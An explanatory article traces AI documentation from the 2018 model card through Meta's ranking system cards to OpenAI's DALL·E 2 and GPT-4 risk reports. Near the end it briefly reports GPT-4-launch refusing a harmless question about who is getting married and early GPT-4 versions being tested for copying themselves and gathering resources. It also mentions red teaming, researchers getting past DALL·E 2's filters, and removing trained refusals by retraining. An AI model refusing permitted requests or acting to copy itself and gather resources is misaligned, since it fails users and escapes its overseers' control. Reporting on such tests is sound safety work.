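# From Model Cards to System Cards in AI Documentation

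## What is a model card, and what did it first report?

A model card is a document that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and describes what its makers built it for, how they tested it and how well it did. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the format in 2018, with a length of one or two pages. A system card describes a whole product or service, in which one or more models run together with other software, protective measures and rules about who may use it. AI companies now use both names. In 2025, Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5, though the two are much the same kind of product.

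### Model and system in one chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's ChatGPT to distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model that takes in text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts over many examples until the outputs are useful. They can't be used without an architecture, which specifies which calculations to run on them and in what order. Together, the weights and architecture determine how the program turns an input into an output. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) treat a model as consisting of only these two parts. They chose this definition after screening 896 academic papers and reviewing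 more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, where they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model".

Some of a chatbot's protective behaviour is stored in its weights. After training the model on very large amounts of data, developers train it further by rewarding outputs that people approve of and penalising others. If people approve of refusing a request for a nerve-agent recipe, the model learns to refuse. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm, and one trained into the weights is a model-level safeguard. Anyone who copies the weights also gets the refusal behaviour, although they can remove it with more training.

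The operator adds software around the model. A system prompt contains standing instructions that come before the user's words. A temperature setting controls how random the choice of each next word is. A database may supply passages for the model to use. Sun and colleagues place all of these outside the model because none of them consists of trained parameters.

It is harder to say whether a filter is part of the model or of the system around it. A filter checks requests or answers and blocks the ones it rates as harmful. Some filters are lists of rules, while others are safety classifiers, separate programs that often have their own trained weights. Sun and colleagues conclude only that a filter belongs to a model in some cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists content filters among the components that surround a model. Treating them this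 way is more useful for reading cards, because an operator can change or remove a filter without changing the chatbot's weights. Filters, access rules and monitoring for abuse are system-level safeguards.

Deployment means making a system available to particular users under particular conditions. A company can keep a system for its own staff, offer it to the public through a website, or sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' programs send requests to the company's servers. It can also make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download, but the download doesn't include the company's filters and monitoring.

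Suppose testers send a chatbot 100 dangerous requests. The model refuses 90 of them, and a filter catches eight of the ten harmful answers that remain. The chatbot fails 2% of the time, but the model without the filter fails 10% of the time, which is the rate for someone running the weights at home. Each rate is correct for one configuration, meaning a particular combination of weights, safeguards, settings and tools. A test result is hard to use if the reader does not know which configuration produced it.

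Courts and regulators have also had to deal with the distinction between model and system. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene materials. The court blamed the developers, not the underlying model, because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, the system, over the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, but any personal data the model's weights had absorbed stayed there.

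### Why researchers wanted a card

Mitchell, Wu and seven colleagues (2018) introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They objected that developers released models with little or no documentation, so people learned of systematic errors only after being harmed by them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote the model card paper, then tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) gives their highest error rate on darker-skinned women as 34.7%.

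Other industries had also been slow to test their products on different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues point out that car makers added dummies with typically female characteristics to their crash tests only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants had led to overdosing in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

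The model card took its form from electronics datasheets, by way of an earlier proposal for datasets. Electronics manufacturers ship every component with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that people who compile training data document it in a similar way. Their questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want software to fill them in, because the aim was largely to make the compilers think. Mitchell and colleagues offered the model card as a companion to these datasheets, to document the trained model rather than the data.

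Gebru and colleagues describe a limit to the analogy with electronics. Engineers build components into systems whose behaviour may be "far removed from the roles of the components themselves". A capacitor's datasheet, for example, does not show whether the radio works. Model cards inherited this limit, since they document a model but not the system it is built into. In the same year, however, researchers at IBM proposed factsheets for whole AI services. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) classes these factsheets as system-level documentation.

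### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues meant a model card to be one or two pages long and to serve many kinds of readers, including developers choosing between models, policymakers, and people affected by a model who might use the card to pursue a remedy. They suggested nine sections, said that the list was not exhaustive, and left writers free to adapt it. The entries could be short, as they are in the paper's example card for a smile detector.

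| Section | What the writer supplies | Entry for the smile detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network, a common design for images |
| Intended Use | Main uses, main users, uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
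| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance, and those that the tests cover | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
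| Training Data | The same detail as for the test data, where possible | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, mitigations, risks, fraught uses | Faces and labels of public figures; no new information inferred |
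| Caveats and Recommendations | Missing groups, further tests, advice to users | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The model card's section on out-of-scope uses borrows from warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's examples is a warning against using a text model on passages shorter than 100 tokens (the short chunks into which such models split text). Mitchell and colleagues wanted the test data to include hard cases as well as typical ones. For a model intended for a workplace whose staff are all alike, they suggested testing it separately on people who resemble the staff and on people who do not, such as children and the elderly.

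The model card keeps ethics in one section, a weakness Gebru and colleagues had already found in their own work on datasheets. When they tried their dataset questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped under one heading, so the researchers spread those questions through the rest of the datasheet. On the smile detector's model card, the ethics section is two short sentences long.

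### Results for each group

Disaggregated evaluation sets a model card apart from an ordinary test report. It means reporting results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. For example, a hypothetical smile detector might miss 45 of 900 smiling faces in group A (5%) and 20 of 100 in group B (20%). The pooled miss rate would be 65 of 1,000, or 6.5%, which doesn't match the rate for either group.

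The pooled rate is an average weighted by group size (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%), so a group that is rare in the test set has little effect on it. If the testers had included only ten faces from group B and the detector had missed two of them, the pooled rate would drop to about 5.2%, even though the detector would be no more accurate for either group.

Splitting the data into smaller groups makes the measured rates less certain. If a model misses 20 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 12% to 28%. If it misses 45 of 900, the interval is roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask writers to publish the uncertainty along with the rates.

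"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends intersectional results, meaning results for combinations of traits. Its example is a lawsuit that failed in 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges concluded that the company could not have done so because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men. Error rates for single traits can hide similar differences. If a detector is tested on 200 smiling faces from each of four groups, it might miss 10 younger men, 30 older men, 30 younger women and 10 older women. The error rate would then be 10% for men, for women, for younger people and for older people, but 5% for younger men and older women and 15% for older men and younger women.

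The paper uses four rates to cover the kinds of mistake a yes-or-no classifier can make, including missed smiles. Calculating all four for the invented detector also requires unsmiling faces. Suppose group A has 900, of which the detector wrongly labels 90 as smiling, and group B has 300, of which it wrongly labels 30.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False negative rate | Share of smiling faces labelled "not smiling" | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
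| False positive rate | Share of unsmiling faces labelled "smiling" | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| False discovery rate | Share of "smiling" labels that are wrong | 90 of 945 (9.5%) | 30 of 110 (27%) |
| False omission rate | Share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong | 45 of 855 (5.3%) | 20 of 290 (6.9%) |

Although the false positive rates are equal, a "smiling" label is wrong nearly three times as often in group B, mostly because smiles are rarer there and false alarms therefore make up more of the positive labels. Different people may care about different rates. In the paper's surveillance example, the people watching may care most about a low false negative rate, so that they miss nobody, while the people being watched may care most about a low false positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all four rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized.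 Some formal definitions of fairness require certain rates to be equal across groups. "Equality of opportunity", for instance, requires equal false negative rates.

### The smile detector

The detector on the sample card gives each face a score and labels it "smiling" if the score passes 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues chose that threshold because all four overall error rates at that threshold lie between 0.04 and 0.14. They estimated the uncertainty in these rates by bootstrap resampling, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test set and measuring how much the rates vary.

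The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so a "smiling" label on an older man's photo was more likely to be wrong. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the detector missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and would be most useful where finding a smile matters more than establishing that there is none, as in an application that collects "fun moments" from a photo library. That advice addresses the missed smiles well but helps less with older men, whose positive labels are the unreliable ones. The card also lacks a count of smiling and unsmiling faces in each group, so readers cannot tell how much of the high false discovery rate comes from older men smiling less often in CelebA.

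CelebA has no labels for race or skin type, so the sample card could not show whether the model had the kind of failure that most motivated the paper, which Buolamwini had exposed. Annotators assigned the age and gender labels by appearance, with two choices for each. Mitchell and colleagues list most of this under caveats and call the dataset a basic proof of concept. They are less careful with the metrics. The card defines both the false discovery rate and the false omission rate as the share of wrong predictions among all predictions, which would make them the same overall error rate.

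### The toxicity classifier

The other sample card describes a model already in public use, the toxicity classifier behind Perspective API. This service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, scores online comments by how likely people are to find them toxic, meaning so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that a reader might leave the discussion. The card recommends using the classifier to help human moderators and give commenters feedback, and advises against using it to fully automate moderation or to judge individuals.

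The worry here was that the classifier had learned to treat the names of frequently attacked groups as signs of toxicity. Real comments are a poor test of this because so many that mention these groups are hostile. The testers therefore used artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms such as "gay" or "lesbian" into templates, some toxic and some harmless.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" measured the result with pinned AUC. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. To calculate pinned AUC for a group, the tester builds a dataset in which half the comments mention the group and half are drawn at random from the full test set, then computes the AUC on that dataset. The pinned AUC falls if harmless comments containing "gay" score as high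 as toxic comments on other subjects.

Version 1 of the classifier did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", which matched complaints from its users. By version 5, Jigsaw had applied techniques to reduce the bias, and performance was much more even. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for a similar comparison, between versions 1 and 6. The score for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.96 and the score for "homosexual" from 0.85 to 0.98. "Heterosexual" already scored 0.98 in version 1.

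Mitchell and colleagues put versions 1 and 5 on one card to argue that developers should update the card with every release. The product's behaviour had changed a good deal between the two versions, but its name had not. A forum still running version 1 but relying on version 5's results would have unknowingly penalised harmless comments by gay users. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) finds that major changes to a model still rarely lead to new documentation.

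Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, also found a fault in pinned AUC. The metric is a weighted average of four comparisons between harmless and toxic comments: within the background data, within the group, and across the two in both directions. The comparison that exposes the bias is between harmless comments about the group and toxic comments from the background, and its weight depends on how many harmless comments about the group are in the test set. When Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless comments containing "gay", version 1's score for the term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier hadn't changed. The sample card avoids this problem if its artificial test set has the same balance of toxic and harmless comments for every term, as Borkan and colleagues' original set did. On real comments, where the balance differs between groups, the metric could make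 a biased model look fairer. Readers can judge such a score only if the card also describes the test data, which is a good reason to include a section on evaluation data.

### What the form left out

The model card includes a warning against fully automated moderation, but nothing in the classifier would stop a website from deleting every comment above a certain score with no human involved. Jigsaw might have checked for this, forbidden it by contract or cut off customers who did it, but the format has no section for recording such measures. It has a place for intended and out-of-scope uses, and one of the ethics prompts covers mitigations that developers applied "during model development". It has no heading for input or output filters, access rules, monitoring after release, or what happens when the model's output feeds into another program. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes how this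 affects buyers, who need to know a model's risks inside the system that will use it.

In 2018, the gap between a model and the system around it caused few problems. A smile detector returns a label and a toxicity classifier returns a score, so testing the model covers most of what its maker supplies. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses "model" and "system" interchangeably. With a chatbot, however, much of what determines whether a dangerous request succeeds lies outside the weights.

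The model card also has no section describing the decision to release the model or the review behind it. Mitchell and colleagues intended cards for models that had already passed a careful review, which found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks.

Developers may withhold some of the information a model card covers. Mitchell and colleagues did not want the section on model details to force anyone to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques. They also accepted that developers might be unable to disclose their training data fully, and asked for a minimum, such as how the data are distributed over the relevant groups. Their own toxicity card falls short of that minimum because it gives no distribution over groups. It describes the training data as proprietary, names Wikipedia and the *New York Times* among the sources of comments, and explains that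 crowdworkers supplied the labels. Later model cards have given the least detail on limitations and evaluation procedures, according to earlier surveys cited in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

Even without withholding anything, the developer has a lot of discretion, because it picks the groups, the metrics, the threshold and the test data. The maker of the invented detector above could publish only its false positive rate, which is 10% in both groups, and leave out the false discovery rate, which is nearly three times as high in one group as in the other. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creator. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, whether or not the writer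 meant to mislead. They wanted cards to be used alongside third-party audits, feedback from a wider range of users, and "adversarial testing", in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. AI developers now usually call this practice red teaming.

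## Why did Meta propose a card for the whole system?

No single model decides what appears in an Instagram feed, and a model card covers only one model. Meta, which owns Instagram, proposed the system card in February 2022 to document all the parts of such a product and how they fit together. Instagram already used model cards internally. *Equity updates* (Brooks, Houston and Wadsworth, 2021) describes them as a kind of questionnaire that made teams consider, before launching a new model, how it might affect particular communities.

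### Earlier documents for AI services

Researchers at IBM had made a similar argument three and a half years before Meta. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) wanted suppliers to document AI services, which customers use through an API without seeing what is inside. A service that translates speech, for example, may combine separate models for recognising speech, translating it and speaking the result. The researchers pointed out that a system made of safe components may be unsafe, and that it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe ones. They first posted their proposal in August 2018, before the model card paper appeared.

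The FactSheet is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets a standard, usually after running its own tests. A FactSheet would cover intended use, test results, bias, resistance to attacks and the date of the last update. If a service contained parts from other companies, its FactSheet could include those companies' FactSheets.

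Microsoft began publishing Transparency Notes in 2019 and later counted 33 of them. *Transparency Note Azure Cognitive Services*, dated March 2019, covers Face API, a service that other companies build into their own facial recognition systems. Microsoft treated the people who operate such a system, the people it is used on and its surroundings as parts of the system. The note gives no general accuracy figure, because accuracy depends on each customer's cameras, settings and staff. A false match also does more harm in a banking app than in a photo app.

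Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS (2022), launched AI Service Cards on 30 November 2022, nine months after Meta's proposal. The first cards covered services that match faces, read identity documents and transcribe speech. Each card has four sections: basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design, and advice on deployment. AWS gave example test results but told customers to also test the services on their own data. By December 2024, AWS (2024) had extended the cards to its Nova generative models.

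These documents mainly help businesses decide whether and how to use a service. Meta also wanted to reach the people scrolling through a feed, who don't choose the models behind it.

### Why model cards were not enough

In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and colleagues credit FactSheets as a forerunner and describe two situations in which model cards and datasheets may fall short. The first is a content-ranking system, which uses several models, ordinary software and human reviewers to handle posts. The second is a model that uses another model's output as its input. For example, an image model may turn each photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what is in the photo, and many other models may use those embeddings. If engineers retrain the image model, the other models' results can change even though those models have stayed the same, and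 their model cards may no longer be accurate.

The accompanying blog post, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), gives the example of image classifiers used in two kinds of system. A moderation system uses a classifier's output to help flag harmful posts, while a recommender system uses it to help choose posts that a person might like. The same mistake could therefore get someone's photo removed in the first system and put a dull photo in someone's feed in the second. A model card can report how often the classifier is wrong, but the consequences of an error depend on the system.

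How components are connected also affects how often the whole system fails. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful posts, and human reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful posts they see, including those the classifier misses. The classifier's model card would be the same whichever posts the reviewers check. If they check every post the classifier lets through, only 1% of harmful posts stay up (5% × 20%). If they instead check only the posts it flags, and restore any they consider harmless, 24% stay up (the 5% the classifier misses, plus 95% × 20% = 19% that the reviewers wrongly restore).

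### The three parts of the proposed card

The card that Procope and colleagues proposed opens with an overview page that briefly describes the system and its purpose, names the card's authors and the current version, and includes a diagram of the components. Software engineers have standard diagrams for complex programs, but machine-learning systems have no equivalent. The paper's example is a fictional content-ranking system that takes in the text, images and video of users' posts. Its diagram shows how different components process each kind of material to compute the final ranking.

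From the overview page, the reader can open the details of each component, which for a model are in a model card of the kind Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. The reader can also open a summary of how the system performs, including parts that aren't models, such as human review. The system card was therefore meant to contain model cards rather than replace them. It also depends on them, because if nobody has written a card for the video model, the reader will find no details for that part of the diagram.

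The last part is a walkthrough, which follows an actual input through the system step by step. For the fictional ranking system, the input could be a post with a caption and a short video. The reader might also be able to change the input, perhaps by replacing the video with a photo, and see whether the post moves down the ranking. This explains the mechanism well, but a single example doesn't show how often the system makes mistakes.

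### The Instagram pilot

Meta released a prototype card for Instagram's feed ranking on 23 February 2022, the day after it published the paper. The pilot covered posts from accounts that a person follows. Analytics India Magazine's *Is Meta's System Card the next step to safer algorithms?* lists eleven components, only one of which has "model" in its name. These are eight of them, with the labels from Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*:

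| Component | Label | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering System | System | Takes out posts that break Instagram's rules |
| Scores Model | Model | Estimates how likely the person is to act on a post, for example by liking it |
| Merge Scores | Action | Combines the scores of photos, videos and other types of post |
| Boosts Library | Action | Raises some posts, such as those from close friends |
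| Integrity Demotions | Rules | Lowers posts that are inappropriate but don't clearly break the rules |
| Sort by Score | Action | Puts the highest scores first |
| Media Type Diversity | Rules | Separates posts of the same type |
| Author Diversity | Rules | Stops one author from filling the feed |

Popular Science's *Meta's new 'system cards' make Instagram's AI algorithm a little less mysterious* quotes one of the rules, which allows no more than three posts in a row from the same account. That rule would explain why a friend's fourth holiday photo appeared further down, and no model card would mention it. The pilot's website also included the walkthrough described in the paper, which let visitors follow an invented user's feed through the ranking steps.

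### The 22 cards of 2023

On 29 June 2023, Meta published system cards for 14 parts of Facebook and eight parts of Instagram, including their feeds, search and notifications. According to Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023), each card has an overview, a summary of the ranking steps, instructions for customising the results and an explanation of some of the system's predictions. Meta included only the ten most important prediction models for each system because it had learned that too much technical detail could make a card harder to understand. Its index of ranking systems has since grown to 30 cards, including cards for Threads and Facebook Dating.

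The predictions rely on signals, which are inputs such as how often a person has liked an author's posts. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, Nick Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced a separate, longer list for experts. It covered most of the signals that Facebook used to rank posts from a person's own network, and roughly how often the system used them.

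Meta's current card for the Instagram feed, *Instagram Feed AI system*, dates from June 2026. The system gathers posts from accounts a user follows and removes any that break the rules. A small, fast model then picks about 700 posts, and other models predict how the user will react to them. Finally, the system scores and sorts about 500 posts, but the card does not explain what happens to the other 200.

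Four of the card's ten predictions are about time: how long the person will spend on a post and on its author's profile, whether they will look at the first post for more than ten seconds, and whether that post will keep them in the feed. Two more are about skipping posts. Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed* identified similar predictions on the 2023 card, including whether a person would spend more than 15 seconds in a session. It concluded that the cards describe how Meta gets people to use its apps for long periods.

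Clegg replied that Meta also measured satisfaction over longer periods and regularly surveyed users, and that a company could not retain people by trying to keep them "doomscrolling forever". The 2026 card offers little support for this. It includes a prediction of whether the person will enjoy a post, but the signals listed for that prediction are likes, comments, reshares, viewing time and type of media, not survey answers. The card doesn't list every signal, so surveys could still be used. Robison (2023), in *Meta is lifting the curtain on Facebook and Instagram’s elusive recommendation algorithms*, raised the possibility that users already understood the systems and disliked them, in which case more explanation would not help.

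Mozilla Foundation's *This is not a system card* objected that the 22 cards did not match Meta's own paper, which called for a step-by-step demonstration with a real input. This objection is a little strict, since Procope and colleagues wrote only that a card "can include" such a demonstration. But the cards' four sections also do not include model cards, which were central to the 2022 design.

Mozilla also found Meta's explanations too technical for ordinary users and not detailed enough for auditors. Both problems remain in Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026. It lists "An embedding to represent the viewer" as a signal without explaining what an embedding is or what this one contains.

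Mozilla's more serious complaint was that Meta did not explain how it made trade-offs, such as how much of a feed should come from friends rather than strangers. The same problem arises when a system combines predictions into a score. Suppose post A has a 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a share, while post B has a 20% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a share. If likes and shares count equally, A ranks first, with 32 points to B's 26. If a share counts as much as five likes, B ranks first, with 50 points to A's 40. Readers of a card that lists both predictions without their weights can't tell which post will rank first. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance. Mozilla saw the cards as a gesture towards complying with the Act.

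Mozilla also doubted that controls such as "Not interested" had much effect, and wanted independent parties to be able to test them. Later audits under the Act included little such testing at Meta, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). Auditors from the accounting firm EY checked that Facebook and Instagram users could easily find and change their recommender option. At YouTube, EY's auditors also compared recommendations before and after changing the options.

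### Difficulties and omissions

Procope and colleagues named three difficulties with their proposal. Experts have to make the diagram and the demonstration largely by hand. Someone has to update the card whenever engineers retrain or replace a model. And a detailed card could help attackers manipulate the system.

Meta has handled upkeep only partly. Its ranking cards show when they were last updated, as the company suggested in 2022, but they don't list what changed. Someone reading only the 2026 Instagram card wouldn't know that an earlier version included the 15-second prediction. FactSheets had a better answer, at least in theory. Arnold and colleagues wanted a new version after every change to a service, and they would have let suppliers add test results but never remove them.

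To address the security problem, Procope and colleagues suggested giving different readers different levels of information. Experts might examine whether the models are appropriate, while users would learn which of their data the system uses, for what purpose and how to opt out. Meta's 2023 release partly followed this plan, with simple cards for users and longer lists of signals for experts. Clegg said the company held back some signals it used to detect harmful content, because publishing them could help people get around its defences. Withholding them is reasonable, but it means the public can't judge those defences unless someone independent can examine them.

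The proposal has no section on how people might misuse the system, how well its safeguards work or why the company decided to release it. The 2026 Instagram card mentions that the system removes posts that break the rules but gives no figure for how many it misses. Procope and colleagues left fairness, robustness and accountability for future work, although FactSheets had already included questions about bias and attacks. A release decision was less relevant to Meta's ranking systems, which people had been using for years before the cards appeared.

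Meta kept to the same approach when it began documenting chatbots. In September 2023, Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) announced system cards for AI that generates text and images, six months after OpenAI used the name "system card" for a report on the risks of releasing GPT-4. Meta's cards included a demonstration of how changing a prompt changes the output. The main headings of the text card, *AI systems that generate text*, are "Overview", "Usage tips", "Data usage" and "What to be aware of".

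## How did OpenAI make the system card a report on release risks?

In April 2022, two months after Meta published its proposal, OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2, a system that draws pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI released *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, by Mishkin, Ahmad and three colleagues, alongside it. The title doesn't include the term "system card", but OpenAI named the file "system-card.md", and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) links to the document as DALL·E 2's system card. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) called the document a model card.

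### The DALL·E 2 risk document

OpenAI organised its system card around what could go wrong with DALL·E 2 and what the company had done about it, whereas Meta's proposed card starts from a diagram of components. In the opening lines, OpenAI promises initial findings on risks and on the measures against them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, reproduces these lines.

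Some of the risks were biases in the model. Vox reprinted two of OpenAI's examples, in which requests for pictures of lawyers and flight attendants gave results with gender and racial bias. Reducing one harm could also cause another. OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of the training data, partly to protect women, and DALL·E 2 then drew fewer women overall. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* suggests two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the filtering classifiers may themselves have been biased. For example, if a filter removes 100 of 500 images of women and 20 of 500 images of men, women's share of the remaining images falls from 50% to about 45%.

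OpenAI also warned that releasing even a harmless preview might lead others to invest in similar technology, because it showed what was possible. The 2018 model card has no section for this kind of risk, which doesn't depend on how accurate or fair the model is.

In February 2022, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. One of their main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first, and OpenAI followed it. About 400 people had access when Vox wrote about the preview, and they could not use it commercially. The two companies' cards probably differ in large part because Instagram's feed was already in use, while OpenAI still had to decide who should get DALL·E 2 and under what restrictions.

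According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), OpenAI reported that it kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers, blocked prompts containing explicit content or celebrities' names, checked the finished images, required users to register and suspended accounts for suspicious activity. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* found no evidence that anyone had used the model to make sexual images of real people on a large scale.

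Users sometimes noticed the safeguards before they noticed anything about the model, and a test of the model alone would have missed these safeguards. Marcus (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, could not test a description of children playing tug-of-war, apparently because a filter had flagged the word "war". Michigan Public (2022) reported a limit of 50 images a day and warnings that repeated violations could lead to suspension. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) criticises those warnings for linking to a policy with eleven categories of forbidden content without identifying which one the user might have violated.

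OpenAI also changed the system during the preview. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that made pictures of people more diverse. The company applied it at the system level, without retraining the model. Outside researchers noticed that DALL·E 2 seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to people's prompts.

### The system in the GPT-4 card

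In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable text model than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The risk report released with it used the new name in its title, *GPT-4 System Card*. One reader on the forum LessWrong was confused to find this 60-page document both on its own and at the back of the GPT-4 technical report.

The first footnote of the GPT-4 system card credits three forerunners: the model card paper, Meta's system cards and the DALL·E 2 risk document. It also says that the card "often takes the system level of analysis", with the system including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Meta had also counted rules as components, but its rules were for ordering posts, while OpenAI's govern users. The GPT-4 card has no diagram of components, walkthrough or set of model cards.

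### Two versions of the model

In the card, OpenAI mainly compares two versions of GPT-4. It had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with few measures against misuse. GPT-4-launch, the version it was about to release, had further training to be helpful and harmless. OpenAI left out the base model, which had only learned to predict the next word, because outside testers found it too hard to use.

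The early version gives readers an idea of the risks the safeguards have to address. In most of the card's paired examples, GPT-4-early gives criminal advice or writes something hateful, and GPT-4-launch apologises and declines. If OpenAI had described only the launch version, readers would have learned that it refused, but not what it could do if the refusals failed.

A few of the pairs show problems with GPT-4-launch's responses. In one, it still writes a hostile sentence about Jewish people, in more formal language than the request. In another, a tester asks who the people getting married are. GPT-4-early invents several couples, all of them a man and a woman in the examples OpenAI highlights. GPT-4-launch replies that it can't give out information about individuals, which avoids the bias but leaves a harmless question unanswered.

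OpenAI warns that it picked the examples to illustrate particular problems, so they don't show how often either version fails. The comparison is between two versions of the model, so it shows what further training achieved but doesn't test the filters and monitoring around GPT-4.

### More than 50 outside experts

In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model, which it calls red teaming. It eventually worked with more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare.

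In each round of testing, OpenAI guessed which areas carried the most risk, the experts tested those areas, and the company adjusted its guesses and added safeguards before the next round. The experts had access to GPT-4-early and some earlier, unfinished versions of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI then did its own adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

Red teaming is good at finding failures that nobody had thought to measure, but poor at estimating how common they are. A chemist who gets one dangerous answer after an afternoon of trying has proved that the model can give it, but not how often other users would get it. OpenAI therefore also built automatic tests, partly on the experts' advice about which ones would be useful. These tests send a model many prompts from a category such as advice on self-harm, and classifiers and human reviewers judge how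 much of the output is unacceptable.

The choice of experts affects what they find. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that many had advanced degrees or industry experience. It thought this had probably influenced how they tested political questions and which risks they took seriously. The company also designed its safeguards mostly in English and had not tested them thoroughly in other languages.

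### Twelve areas of risk

The card sorts the findings into twelve overlapping areas.

| Area | One of the findings or concerns |
| --- | --- |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points above GPT-3.5 at avoiding them in general questions |
| Harmful content | GPT-4-early produced hate speech and help with planning violence |
| Representation, allocation and quality of service | Some versions hedged on whether women should be allowed to vote |
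| Disinformation | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor |
| Weapons | It shortened some research by several hours, but its answers were often vague or wrong |
| Privacy | Combined with outside data, it might help to identify people |
| Cybersecurity | It drafted realistic deceptive emails but was poor at exploiting flaws in software |
| Risky emergent behaviours | Early versions failed to copy themselves and gather resources without help |
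| Interactions with other systems | With extra tools, it found chemicals that a tester could buy |
| Economic impacts | It might eventually affect even jobs that need years of education |
| Acceleration | Its release might speed up a race between AI developers |
| Overreliance | People may stop checking a model that is usually right |

The twelve areas cover a much wider range of risks than the smile detector's card had to. Both systems can be wrong more often for some people than for others, but GPT-4 can also do harm by giving accurate, useful answers to people who would misuse them. Several of the areas concern this risk.

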